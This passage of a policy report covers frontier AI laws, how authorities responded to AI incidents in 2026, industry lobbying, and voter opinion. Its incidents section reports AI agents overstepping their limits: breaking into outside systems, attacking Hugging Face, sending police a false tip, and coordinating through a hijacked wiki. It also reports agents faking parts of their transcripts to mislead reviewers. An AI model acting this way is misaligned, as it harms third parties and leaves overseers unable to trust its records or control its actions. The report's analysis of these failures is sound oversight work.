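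Britain makes these laws harder to explain, because its government has had more technical help than most and has not passed one. The AI Security Institute, founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, employs researchers who test frontier models before release, with the developers' agreement. In July 2024 the new Labour government promised legislation on the developers of the most powerful models. It had a large majority in the House of Commons, and the House of Lords can usually delay a bill by about a year but not block it. In September 2026 there was still no such bill, and the institute still can't compel developers to hand over a model or delay a release.

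These cases suggest that having few veto players, the people or bodies whose consent a law needs, is not enough to produce a law. Britain has very few and passed nothing. The EU has many more, since the Commission must propose a law and both the Parliament and a large majority of member states must approve it, yet the EU passed the strictest law. Fewer obstacles may still have helped the American states. None of their legislatures has a filibuster like the US Senate's, so a simple majority and the governor's signature were enough. But California had the same institutions in 2024, when SB 1047 failed, as in 2025, when SB 53 passed.

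George Tsebelis's model is a better explanation if we ask what each veto player expected to happen without a law. Without the Act, European governments risked having 27 different sets of national rules, which would have made it harder to sell AI across the single market, so even governments that disliked parts of the Act could prefer it to no law. British ministers faced no such risk, since nobody else was about to regulate frontier models in England or Scotland. They also had a reason to wait, because a strict law might have annoyed the Trump administration and discouraged American companies from investing. British newspapers reported in early 2025 that ministers had delayed the bill partly to stay in step with Washington.

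Having a bill ready also helped, as it did with American drug law. When ChatGPT made general-purpose AI a political issue, the EU already had a bill halfway through the process and could add to it. SB 53 used parts of SB 1047, and New York and Illinois borrowed from California. But Congress had drafts too, so having a draft isn't enough.

Industry consent seems to explain what the state laws contain better than why they exist. California's legislature passed SB 1047 over strong opposition from large technology companies, and the governor vetoed it. SB 53, which Anthropic supported, required much less and passed the state Senate by 37 votes to none. In New York, too, the governor obtained the main concessions. Governors face voters across a whole state and have to worry about its economy and tax revenue, which may make them more receptive than legislators to companies that threaten to leave.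 Illinois is the exception, because it imposed audits on developers and the other two states did not. Airia (2026), a software company, put the vote in the Illinois House at 110 to 0.

Each state gave the work to an existing body, an emergency services agency or a financial regulator, which avoided a fight over creating a new one. SB 1047 would have created a new Board of Frontier Models, but the EU also created a new body, its AI Office, and Britain had a specialist institute without a law for it to enforce. An existing bureaucracy makes it easier to pass a bill that politicians already want, but it doesn't seem to make them want one.

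These explanations rest on few cases. The three states copied each other, so they count as little more than one case, and all three had Democratic governors and legislatures. Most states passed no frontier law, and a proper test would compare the states that tried and failed with those that succeeded. Still, the timing suggests that later states built on California's law. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* quotes Newsom offering the law as a model for others, "especially in the absence of a comprehensive federal framework". Within ten months of his signature, New York had added a regulator that can write rules, and Illinois had added audits. If Congress set a ceiling on state laws, the next state could not add to them in this way.

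## How authorities responded to the AI incidents of 2026

California's reporting law had been in force for about six months when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. Over the next three months, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed a series of cases in which their models had entered or misused other organisations' computer systems, mostly during testing. Reports of these cases are useful evidence on two of the five tests: knowledge (how long authorities took to learn what had happened) and enforcement (what they could then make the developers do).

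### The incidents

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face while the company was testing their hacking abilities. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation began exchanging messages, and roughly 700 of them joined the attack, according to a review by the AI safety nonprofits METR and Redwood Research, summarised in MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Lawmakers Call for Swift Action on AI Safeguards*. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company concluded on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, and it told the public the next day.

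MeriTalk's *House Democrats Urge Johnson to Hold Hearings With AI CEOs* called this the first known cyberattack by autonomous AI, but earlier cases had gone unnoticed. OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search the records of its own tests, and Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. The earliest of these cases dated from April. SecurityWeek reported that in August Anthropic found a fourth case, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

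An OpenAI agent had also entered an online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, on 18 June. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the event.

Some later cases were less alarming but involved governments directly. Anthropic had asked Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its cheaper models, to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). On 18 July the model came across a page about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and sent the police a false tip, which their system marked as spam. Another Anthropic model submitted 20 visa applications through the State Department's public website, but the department processed none of them.

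The table gives four dates for each case. The last column shows the first formal step that became public, excluding letters from members of Congress who could not compel an answer.

| Case (all 2026) | When it happened | When the developer knew | When a public authority knew | When an authority acted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude enters one organisation | January | August | September at the latest | 30 September: US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) reveals an investigation |
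| Claude enters three more organisations | From April | Late July | 30 July at the latest | 30 September: the same investigation |
| Claude submits visa applications | May and August | Late September | 8 October | 9 October: White House task force demands incident reports |
| OpenAI agent enters the Medicare portal | 18 June | August | 10 September | 6 October: parliamentary hearing |
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 21 July at the latest | September: Senator Josh Hawley opens an inquiry |
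| Claude sends a false tip to police | 18 July | Late September | Early October | 9 October: the same demand |

"At the latest" marks the date of a public announcement, since an agency may have heard privately earlier. Several other cases have too few published dates to include. Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites* reports that OpenAI confirmed its agents had interfered with websites of the Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission. Infosecurity Magazine reports that OpenAI also confirmed the agents had taken over a small German wiki to exchange messages.

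### Most of the delay came before anyone knew

Philadelphia's police called the delay in detecting and reporting the false tip "unacceptable" (Geo News, *Anthropic discloses fake murder tip to police among new rogue AI incidents*, 2026). Most of that delay was in detection, since Anthropic took more than two months to notice the tip and then told the police within about two weeks. It took more than four months to find the visa application from May and at least six to find the break-in from January.

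Deadlines in reporting laws usually run from when a developer discovers an incident. If Australia had required OpenAI to report the Medicare case within 48 hours of learning about it, the government would still have heard between 46 and 76 days after the event, depending on when in August OpenAI learned of it. The government actually heard after 84 days.

A deadline that starts when developers discover an incident also gives them a reason not to search thoroughly. Lawmakers could address this by requiring developers to monitor their agents continuously or to review the records of every test within a fixed time. Anthropic says it has since built tools that automatically detect and block this sort of behaviour. An outside examiner could check whether they work.

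The state laws would have done little even if the incidents had been detected faster. New York's and Illinois's laws were not yet in force. California's rule on loss of control did not apply because nobody appears to have been hurt. Its rule on models that deceive their developers might conceivably cover some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face. California did not require a report of the false tip or the visa applications.

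### Why nobody can count the incidents

Ten House members from both parties complained in September that the public was relying on developers' "self-selected public reporting", according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails*. They were right that the public evidence depends on what developers choose to look for and report. Anthropic started its search because of OpenAI's disclosure, so without the attack on Hugging Face, most of the Anthropic cases might still be unknown. Another developer may have had as many incidents but never searched for them.

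Anthropic's first review covered about 141,000 transcripts, the records of what a model did in a test, and found three break-ins, which would be a rate of about one in 47,000. But the review missed a batch of transcripts that contained the January case. Anthropic found that batch only while gathering material for METR. The rate also covers only hacking tests in which the model probably had internet access, so it doesn't measure how often the same models misbehave for paying customers.

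Records of what AI agents did may be unreliable. METR and Redwood found that OpenAI's agents had successfully faked part of the record in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. The reviewers described this as small-scale, but it is a problem for any oversight that depends on reading transcripts.

The disclosed cases can show that something went wrong and how long people took to react, but not whether incidents are becoming more common or whether Anthropic's models are more dangerous than those of a company that has published nothing. A company that searches harder for incidents will look worse, and if lawmakers punish every disclosure, companies could disclose less.

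### The Federal Trade Commission

The FTC protects American consumers from unfair or deceptive business practices. *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (Walker, 2026) reported that the agency's investigation of AI companies became public on 30 September, amid scrutiny of security incidents the companies had not previously disclosed. On 14 October the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, a type of subpoena, each more than 50 pages long. According to Curi, the FTC asked for documents on security incidents and safeguards, as well as marketing materials and privacy policies.

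The subpoenas probably cover marketing materials because the commission can act against a company for deception if it falsely told customers that its testing was secure. Unfairness is harder to prove, because the commission has to show substantial injury to consumers that they could not reasonably avoid, and Hugging Face was not a customer of the product that attacked it. The commission does have a useful precedent in its past cases against companies that took poor care of consumers' data, as The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms* points out.

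Andrew Ferguson, the commission's chair, has argued that the systems were carrying out instructions and that developers should answer for the damage. This is a sensible way to apply existing law because it avoids the question of whether software can break the law by itself. Criminal law fits these cases much less well. Pennsylvania's law against false reports to the police applies to "a person" who knows the report is false, and the main federal hacking law requires intent. President Trump said in September that the government already had enough criminal and regulatory authority over AI companies. Based on these cases, he seems closer to right about regulatory authority than about criminal authority.

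On 26 October the commission demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. It had announced no legal action against Anthropic or OpenAI by 4 November, according to Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026). The commission generally can't fine a company for a first breach of the ban on unfair or deceptive practices. It usually obtains an order requiring the company to change its conduct, and can seek penalties if the company breaks the order. Such an order might require years of outside audits, as the commission's privacy settlements often have. That requirement would be close to what Congress has declined to legislate.

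The investigation also covers METR, the nonprofit that both developers used to examine their incidents. The commission may have good reason to want METR's evidence, but METR gets access by invitation, and developers may be less willing to invite an evaluator whose files could end up with a regulator.

The Federal Trade Commission is less independent than it was. Trump dismissed both of its Democratic members in 2025, and Boursorama's *La FTC s'intéresse à l'IA de Google dans les établissements scolaires* reported that two of its five seats were filled, both by Republicans. Under the Supreme Court's ruling in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the president can remove those two as well.

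### A White House order without a penalty

Ferguson is also a co-chair of the Super Intelligence Force, the White House task force on AI. On 9 October, Anthropic told the task force about the visa applications and other misuse of websites. The task force responded the same day, announcing that all AI companies must disclose incidents immediately and repair the damage. It said this was "not optional" in a statement that Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) printed in full in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*.

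The response was very fast, and it came from people whom the president can instruct directly. But the statement cited only national security and a memorandum of understanding with the developers. It mentioned no statute that requires companies to report and no penalty for those that fail to. If a company refused, the government might have to cancel its contracts or rely on some other law. The task force began work in mid-October with a 120-day deadline (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*), which would fall around mid-February 2027.

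Another co-chair, Emil Michael, led the Defense Department's side of its dispute with Anthropic. Six weeks earlier, a judge had ruled that the government unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic in that dispute. Anthropic had clearly done something that called for a response, and the task force applied its demand to every developer. Still, Anthropic has some reason to doubt that officials will treat it like its competitors, and it warned investors to expect disproportionate scrutiny. The worry here is that officials might use oversight to retaliate against a company, whereas worries about independence usually concern regulatory capture.

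### What Congress could ask and what it could demand

On 10 August, within three weeks of OpenAI's disclosure, 19 House Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson to schedule public hearings with Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. Greg Casar also led letters to both companies. The letter to OpenAI contained 23 questions to be answered by 24 August, including whether a model had left instructions to help its successor escape its constraints, according to *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline* (Stanciuc, 2026).

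These were good questions, but the Democrats who asked them were in the minority and could not call a hearing or issue a subpoena without Republican help. Neither chief executive had replied publicly by the time MeriTalk reported on the letters. In mid-September the House left for the election campaign a day early.

In the Senate, Hawley's inquiry into the Hugging Face attack had a stronger basis, because Republicans held the majority and he chaired a subcommittee. Congress can hold a witness who defies a subpoena in contempt and refer the case for prosecution. His subcommittee heard from Daniel Kokotajlo, an outside critic, at the end of September. The public learned something about the risks from the hearing, but it was not a substitute for the company's records. When the new Congress meets, Republicans will lose the majority and Hawley will lose the chair. The inquiry's future will then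 depend on Democrats, who may prefer to start their own.

According to the National Law Review, the 48-hour reporting request from House Democratic committee leaders to five frontier developers also covers misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developer did not intend. This makes the request broader than the state laws, and its deadline is usually shorter, but companies may lawfully ignore it.

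The companies do have a reason to comply. Democrats gain subpoena power on 3 January 2027, and a company that has ignored a voluntary request can expect a subpoena. But committees will have to choose what to investigate. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) tracks the technology investigations that members have said they plan, and many of the entries from late November are about Nvidia. Jensen Huang's testimony showed that Congress can get an executive to appear quickly when the majority wants to. The risk for AI safety is that committees spend their time on a newer scandal.

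### Australia and the European Union

Australia's parliament held a hearing on the Medicare case on 6 October, 26 days after OpenAI told the government about it. OpenAI had apologised in September. Australian parliamentary committees can generally summon witnesses and demand documents, and either chamber can punish contempt with up to six months in prison or a fine. The maximum fine for a company is A$25,000, a negligible sum for OpenAI. A committee would also struggle to enforce a summons against an executive who stayed in California.

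The hearing was useful mostly because the company was questioned in public. Medicare holds sensitive information about nearly everyone in Australia, so voters had an interest in knowing why they had waited 12 weeks to hear about the break-in. But although Australia was the victim of the incident, it had almost no authority over the decision that caused it, because it could not oblige OpenAI to change how it tests models in the United States.

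The European Commission, which had stronger enforcement powers, sent binding requests for information under provisions of the AI Act that had taken effect only on 2 August. A developer that refuses to answer or gives a misleading answer can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide revenue, or up to $600 million for a company with revenue of $20 billion. Unlike the FTC, the Commission can impose a fine for the refusal itself, though the company can challenge the fine in the EU's courts.

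The Act's duties generally cover models on the European market, so a developer might argue that the Commission has no right to ask about an unreleased model, such as the one OpenAI used in the test that led to the Hugging Face attack. The Act also protects trade secrets in companies' answers, so the AI Office may learn a great deal that European voters never see. That would make it harder for voters to judge whether the Office is doing its job.

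### Staff, money and access

Someone in government has to understand the documents. This job falls to the AI Office in the European Union, the AI Security Institute in Britain, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the United States. The US center is a small team in the National Institute of Standards and Technology and was called the AI Safety Institute until June 2025.

The figures below mostly date from 2024 and 2025, and the three bodies do different jobs, so they allow only a rough comparison.

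| | EU AI Office | UK AI Security Institute | US Center for AI Standards and Innovation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | More than 125, many of them not working on frontier models | More than 100 technical staff | A small team within a standards agency |
| Budget | About €46.5 million to set it up | About £66 million a year | Up to $10 million in the 2024 federal budget |
| Pay | From roughly €4,000 a month for contract specialists | Roughly £65,000 to £145,000 a year for researchers | Ordinary federal scale, with a ceiling just under $200,000 a year |
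| Access to models | By law, for models on the EU market | By developers' consent | By developers' consent |

None of them can match developers' pay, which is often several times these salaries for experienced researchers. Some people will accept less money for public service, and Britain's institute has recruited from leading AI companies. Computing costs are a harder problem. If government researchers used as much AI as the median OpenAI researcher did in October 2026, $10 million would cover the AI use of about 17 researchers for a working year at list prices, with nothing left for their salaries.

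Britain has probably built the strongest testing team of the three, but the team relies on companies to give it access voluntarily. In September the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had not given the institute access to Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. Liam Byrne, a Labour MP, responded that Britain could not lead on AI security if its institute couldn't test the most advanced models first. Anthropic announced an agreement with METR the next day, according to Infosecurity Magazine. METR may examine the company's systems very well, but it does not report to any parliament.

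Consent has worked well at other times. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) recounts that the institute tested Claude Mythos 5 over the summer and reported on 4 August that the model had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the tests. A public body could see the incident in its own records instead of waiting for the developer to find it. But the test that went wrong was also the institute's own, and government testers need secure facilities as much as companies do, which also cost money.

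The AI Office can demand access but has fewer specialists to use it than Britain's institute. Outside experts can make up some of the difference. The AI Act lets the Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf, and the Commission has set aside about €9 million for outside technical help with AI safety. Britain's institute, however, can get a legal right of access only if Parliament passes the law that the government promised in 2024.

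## Lobbying, campaign money and the question of capture

AI developers lobby the same governments that need their consent to test models, and in the United States AI companies and their investors also help fund election campaigns. Records of this spending help in judging how independent the overseers are. They show fairly well what companies want and how much they will pay for it, but they do not show what effect the money had.

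### What the lobbying records count

Federal lobbyists must report every quarter who pays them, how much, and which subjects they raise. Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026) puts lobbyists' income from AI work at almost $130 million in 2025. Microsoft, Meta and Google spent the most, but some of the biggest increases came from OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI's reported spending had already risen from $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024, and Anthropic's from $280,000 to $720,000. Nvidia, whose chips most developers use, reported about $640,000 for 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic both set new records in the first quarter of 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *The Web of Tech Power Fighting to Shape the Future of AI* (2026).

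The best-known figure comes from Public Citizen, a campaign group that favours tighter regulation of business. Its researchers analysed five years of lobbying records for *Generative Influence* (2026). The group's summary, *One in Four Federal Lobbyists Now Work on AI*, says that more than 3,500 people, a quarter of all federal lobbyists, reported lobbying on AI at least once in 2025. That number had grown by nearly 170% in three years.

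"Work on AI" is a generous description, because the count rests on keywords that include autonomous vehicles and data centres, as Fergus Argyll, a user of the forum LessWrong, pointed out. A hospital lobbyist who mentioned AI once counts the same as someone who works full-time for OpenAI, and software and services companies account for only 30% of the total. AI also appears to account for little of the money spent on lobbying. Federal lobbying revenue exceeded $5 billion in 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Social Media ‘Unlobbyists’ Sway Powerful But Dodge Disclosure* (2026), so $130 million would be less than 3% of it, if the two totals are comparable.

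The records also omit paid influencers, public relations, polling, and former lawmakers who advise clients on strategy, according to Bloomberg Law. GAO's *2025 Lobbying Disclosure* explains that the legal definition of a lobbyist excludes anyone who spends less than 20% of their time for a client on lobbying, so a chief executive can meet the president without registering. If Jensen Huang's meeting with President Trump helped keep chip limits out of the 2025 defence bill, it had far more effect than the money spent on it would suggest.

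### Two networks of AI money

A super PAC is a committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it doesn't coordinate with the candidates it supports. The first large one focused on AI, Leading the Future, began in August 2025 and supports light federal regulation. By April 2026, it and its affiliates said they had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Leading the Future itself raised $25 million in the first quarter, all from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and its two founders. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, has also been a major donor.

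A rival network, Public First, started a few months later to support candidates who want stricter rules. Its nonprofit arm had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, according to *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (Scripps News, 2026). *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic stipulated that its money could not go towards elections. But a group can spend other donors' money on campaigns and Anthropic's on everything else, so the condition may make little practical difference.

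The table uses figures from a Bloomberg article that appeared as NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spent on the 2026 elections | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Supported candidates who won seats in Congress | 41 of 48, with two races undecided | 10 of 17 |
| Spent on Alex Bores's primary | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |

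Leading the Future's record looks better, but many of its candidates were running in safe seats and would probably have won anyway. Only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general election races by late October, according to Sledge. The one large late bet was on Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina. Leading the Future and a linked group spent between $4.1 million and $4.8 million on her, depending on the count. She lost in a state that Trump had carried by 18 points (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026, *Dems made Big Tech a foil*).

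The winning candidates Public First backed include Scott Wiener, who wrote California's frontier AI law, and Manny Rutinel, who helped write Colorado's AI law. Its success shows that not all AI money is spent opposing regulation, but lawmakers' independence remains a concern. Anthropic and its chief executive helped fund the network that helped both men win, and both will vote on bills that cover the company.

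The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that groups with AI money ran advertisements in Texas that never mentioned AI. This weakens any claim that the winners have a mandate on AI, since voters can't approve or reject a policy that nobody told them was at stake.

### The race against Alex Bores

Alex Bores, the New York assemblymember who introduced the state's RAISE Act, ran in the Democratic primary for a Manhattan seat in the US House. Leading the Future made him its first major target. On 23 June 2026 he lost with 35% of the vote to Micah Lasher's 39.1%, according to AInauten's *The $27 million AI proxy war over Alex Bores*, a summary of an article in The Verge.

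Bores, a politician who wrote an AI safety law, lost a New York congressional primary after the industry's donors spent $8 million against him. His supporters spent far more than his opponents, so higher spending alone doesn't explain the result. Bloomberg put his supporters' spending at $15 million, and AInauten, which may count more groups, put it at $19.26 million. The winner, Lasher, also had the advantage of being chosen by the retiring congressman, Jerry Nadler, as his successor (NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary*).

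The margin was four points, so the attacks might still have decided the race. They might also have helped him by making him, a state legislator, nationally known. We can't tell from one election, because nobody knows how he would have done without the spending on either side.

Leading the Future may have most wanted to influence other legislators. A state senator considering a run for Congress now knows that sponsoring an AI bill could bring $8 million in attack ads. If this deters legislators, the effect will be hard to measure, because it will consist of bills that nobody introduces. So far the attacks have also hurt the network's own fundraising. After the race, OpenAI employees objected so strongly that Brockman backed out of a planned $25 million donation, according to NDTV Profit, and the network's only named Democratic donor, Ron Conway, said he would not give again.

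### Why spending does not measure influence

Groups often spend most when they expect to lose. A large sum can therefore be a sign of weakness, and a group that everyone fears may not need to spend anything. Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, spent about $40 million in 2024 to defeat Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, a critic of the industry. The following year, Congress passed a law that the industry wanted. But members may have had other reasons to vote for it, and Brown won a Senate seat again in 2026.

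Industry interests lost in several other cases. In March 2026 Illinois Democrats nominated Juliana Stratton for the Senate, although Fairshake had spent more than $10 million against her, and nominated La Shawn Ford, who had supported state regulation of AI and crypto, for a House seat (Fortune (2026)). Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, Florida's new governor, who then came out for state AI rules that its donors oppose. Several of the biggest companies also wanted state AI laws suspended, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 against it.

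Political scientists have found a similar pattern on other subjects. For *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), Frank Baumgartner and four colleagues followed 98 issues in Washington and found only a weak link between a side's resources and its success. Wealthy groups often opposed each other, and most attempts to change policy failed regardless of who backed them.

That last finding helps the opponents of AI regulation, who mostly want Congress to do nothing. A determined opponent has to stop a bill only once. Leading the Future's spokesman reminded reporters after the election that no AI regulation could pass without 60 votes in the Senate. But when a bill dies, the lobbyists who opposed it can claim credit for a defeat they did not cause. Opposition from Trump and the Republican leaders could have been enough to stop the frontier bills even if nobody had lobbied.

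Campaign donations do seem to help people get meetings with officials. In an experiment that Joshua Kalla and David Broockman published in 2016, a campaign group asked 191 congressional offices for meetings with local people who had donated to campaigns. Senior officials made themselves available three to four times as often when the request revealed that these people were donors. AI donors seem to value access to whoever is in charge. People and companies with links to the industry gave $108,887 to support Speaker Mike Johnson and $104,300 to support Hakeem Jeffries, the Democrat due to replace him (Citation Needed's *Elections*).

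### How influence becomes capture

Lobbying alone isn't regulatory capture, because companies know things that lawmakers need to know and have a right to object to bad rules. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), Daniel Carpenter and David Moss argue that anyone alleging capture should say what the public interest required, and show that policy moved away from it towards what the industry wanted and that the industry's efforts caused this.

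New York's RAISE Act comes fairly close to being a case of capture, because Governor Hochul obtained a weaker version after technology companies lobbied. But people disagree about whether the original bill served the public better, and Hochul could say that she wanted New York's law to match California's.

The main study of how capture might happen in AI is *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), by Kevin Wei and three co-authors. They interviewed 17 experts on AI policy, who worried mainly about three outcomes: no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that puts too much weight on some goals over others. Fifteen of the 17 mentioned agenda-setting, in which companies influence what problems lawmakers take up and what solutions seem realistic. Thirteen mentioned advocacy, ten mentioned the industry's influence on academic research, and nine mentioned its control of information.

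Those numbers count the experts who thought of each channel and don't measure how well it works. The study also came out before either super PAC network existed. There have since been examples of most of the channels. Leach's 2026 study of Senate hearings, in which the technology industry was the largest group of witnesses, concerns agenda-setting. Anthropic's removal of evidence from METR's report, whatever its reason, is a clear case of control over information.

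Advocacy includes helping to write bills. In the autumn of 2026, AI developers and advocacy groups were commenting on the safety bill that senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were drafting, before the public had seen it (Semafor). Congressional staff are short of time and technical knowledge, so it helps them when a company supplies usable wording. The outlet Punchbowl later reported, citing unnamed sources, that disagreements with Anthropic had put the senators' agreement on hold, according to Newsquawk (2026). If true, this is stronger evidence of influence than any spending total, though it doesn't show whether Anthropic thought the draft too strict or too weak.

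Staff also move between government and industry. Tony Samp, the founding director of the Senate AI Caucus, now heads AI policy at DLA Piper, a law firm whose clients include OpenAI, and former senator Richard Burr works there too (Bloomberg Government). A 2012 study by Jordi Blanes i Vidal, Mirko Draca and Christian Fons-Rosen suggests that clients pay lobbyists partly for their connections. When a senator left office, lobbyists who had once worked for that senator lost 24% of their income on average, even though their expertise had not changed. But banning such moves would deter many engineers from government jobs, because they would not take a job that closed off later work in their own field.

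### OpenAI's call and Anthropic's draft bill

Some developers lobby for regulation. In June 2026 OpenAI published *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026), which proposed basing a national framework on what the state laws have in common and strengthening the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Anthropic published its own framework eight days later. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) noted that the two differ sharply, because an evaluator could not stop a model's release under OpenAI's plan, while the government could block or reverse one under Anthropic's.

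OpenAI went further on 9 September, after the Hugging Face attack, when its head of global affairs, Lehane (2026), called for mandatory national rules based on what models can do in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*. He also promised to keep supporting state bills until Congress acted. OpenAI backed four California bills on independent safety assessments, standards for auditors, screening for biological threats, and children's use of chatbots (Washington Examiner's *OpenAI backs slew of California AI bills while calling for national regulation*). Governor Newsom signed two of them. Anthropic had supported California's SB 53 the year before.

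Anthropic then drafted its own bill. Politico reported on 16 October that the company had been showing the draft to members of Congress, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The bill would require developers to test their models, publish the findings and submit to regular reviews by outside evaluators. An evaluator who found an imminent danger would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department. A company spokesperson said the draft put the June framework into practice, but the draft looks narrower on some points. The table compares Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which introduced the framework, with press and legal accounts of the draft, including Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

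| | Framework (June 2026) | Draft bill (October 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Grounds for blocking a model | Significant risk of catastrophic harm | Foreseeable, imminent risk of over $1 billion in damage, or of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries |
| Dangers covered | Biological, cyber, loss of control, automated AI research | Biological weapons, cyberattacks, a model evading its developer's control |
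| Who could block it | The government, with safeguards against misuse | A federal judge in Washington, if the Commerce Department asks |
| State laws | Override them only with a federal law at least as strong as the framework | Would override some on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting |

"Imminent" is the most important word in the draft. A risk can be significant without being imminent, as when a model could help someone make a pathogen but nobody is known to be trying. The government might have to wait until the danger was close, which would be too late for a model that people can copy. The Commerce Department would also rely heavily on evaluators paid by the developers, though the evaluators' fees could not depend on the result.

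The House's FRONTIER Act has almost the same damage figures and also requires an imminent risk, so Anthropic's conditions are less unusual than they appear. The clearest difference is that the FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary halt a model without first going to a judge. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called Anthropic's draft "pretty reasonable" and said it was more than other frontier developers had done, but he considered it weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

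Anthropic has an understandable reason to want a judge involved. The Pentagon banned it in February, and in June the government forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. Requiring a court's approval would protect developers from officials who wanted to punish them. It would also slow the response to a real emergency, although courts can issue urgent orders within days.

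### Sincere concern or self-interest?

The companies may mean what they say. Their staff see the newest models first, and each company may fear that a competitor will cut corners if it alone is careful. They may also want rules because large companies can pay for compliance when smaller competitors can't, and because a federal law would free them from stricter state laws. In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle described a similar mix of motives behind bans on Sunday alcohol sales, which Baptists supported for moral reasons and bootleggers supported because the bans were good for business.

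The claim about smaller competitors fits the documents poorly. Anthropic's framework would cover only companies that earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion on AI research and development, so a start-up would have no duties under it until it was very large. The rules might still burden a fast-growing rival, but a company that mainly wanted to keep newcomers out would be unlikely to exempt nearly all of them.

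The claim about state law has better evidence. OpenAI earlier asked Newsom to treat developers as complying with California's requirements if they had a safety agreement with a federal agency or had signed the EU's code of practice (OpenAI). Since those agreements are voluntary, a company could have replaced a legal duty with a voluntary commitment. In its June framework, Anthropic (2026) argued instead that overriding state law should be narrow and that following federal rules should not protect a company from liability under state law. Its October draft would override state rules on three subjects in return for a power to block models that looks weaker than the one it proposed in June.

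It would help to know whether the companies ask for any rules that would seriously constrain them. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, well-funded developers already do everything OpenAI wants Congress to require. Such a law would therefore change little for them now, though it would at least stop them from dropping those practices later. Supporting Daniel Kokotajlo's proposal to the Senate to limit how much computing power developers may use for AI research would be a much more convincing sign of concern.

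Private documents also reveal more than public statements. In 2023, while Sam Altman was touring the world to call for regulation, Time magazine published a paper that OpenAI had sent to European officials the year before. The paper argued that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system. Anthropic's draft became public only because people who knew of it talked to Politico. If Congress published the comments and draft wording it receives from companies, voters could compare what each company asks for in private with what it says in public.

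Congress may soon provide a better test. Lori Trahan's November outline of the FRONTIER Act would let states keep stricter protections, so a company that supported it would gain federal rules without escaping California's. Opposition would be harder to interpret, because a developer that sincerely wants safety rules might also want only one set of them. Opposition would be more informative if the company also offered to accept equally strict federal duties in exchange for a single national standard.

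## What voters, legislators and citizens' panels show

Groups with AI money ran election advertisements in Texas that never mentioned AI, but many voters were thinking about it anyway. Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* reported that 56% of voters in a November 2026 NBC exit poll called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Polls, local ballots and citizens' panels are evidence mainly about legitimacy, because they show what people want from the bodies that act in their name. Surveys and interviews of officials are also evidence about knowledge.

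### What the exit poll measured

The 56% combines the 23% who answered "crucial" and the 33% who answered "major", according to Nazzaro and Frazin in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*. The question covered both AI and data centres, so a voter angry about an electricity bill and a voter afraid of rogue AI could give the same answer. Press reports made the result harder to interpret, because Nazzaro and Frazin describe the question as being about data centres alone, while the Free Press Journal mentions both.

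The question also did not make voters choose between issues. The AP Voter Poll surveyed about 80,000 people, according to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), and more than half of voters called government corruption crucial to their vote. *How Trump and Republicans lost the 2026 midterm elections* (Boak, Yoo and Lodhi, 2026) reports that slightly fewer said the same of the cost of living. The two surveys may have used different wording, but AI was clearly a secondary issue for most people. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) likewise calls data centres a major factor but not the most crucial one.

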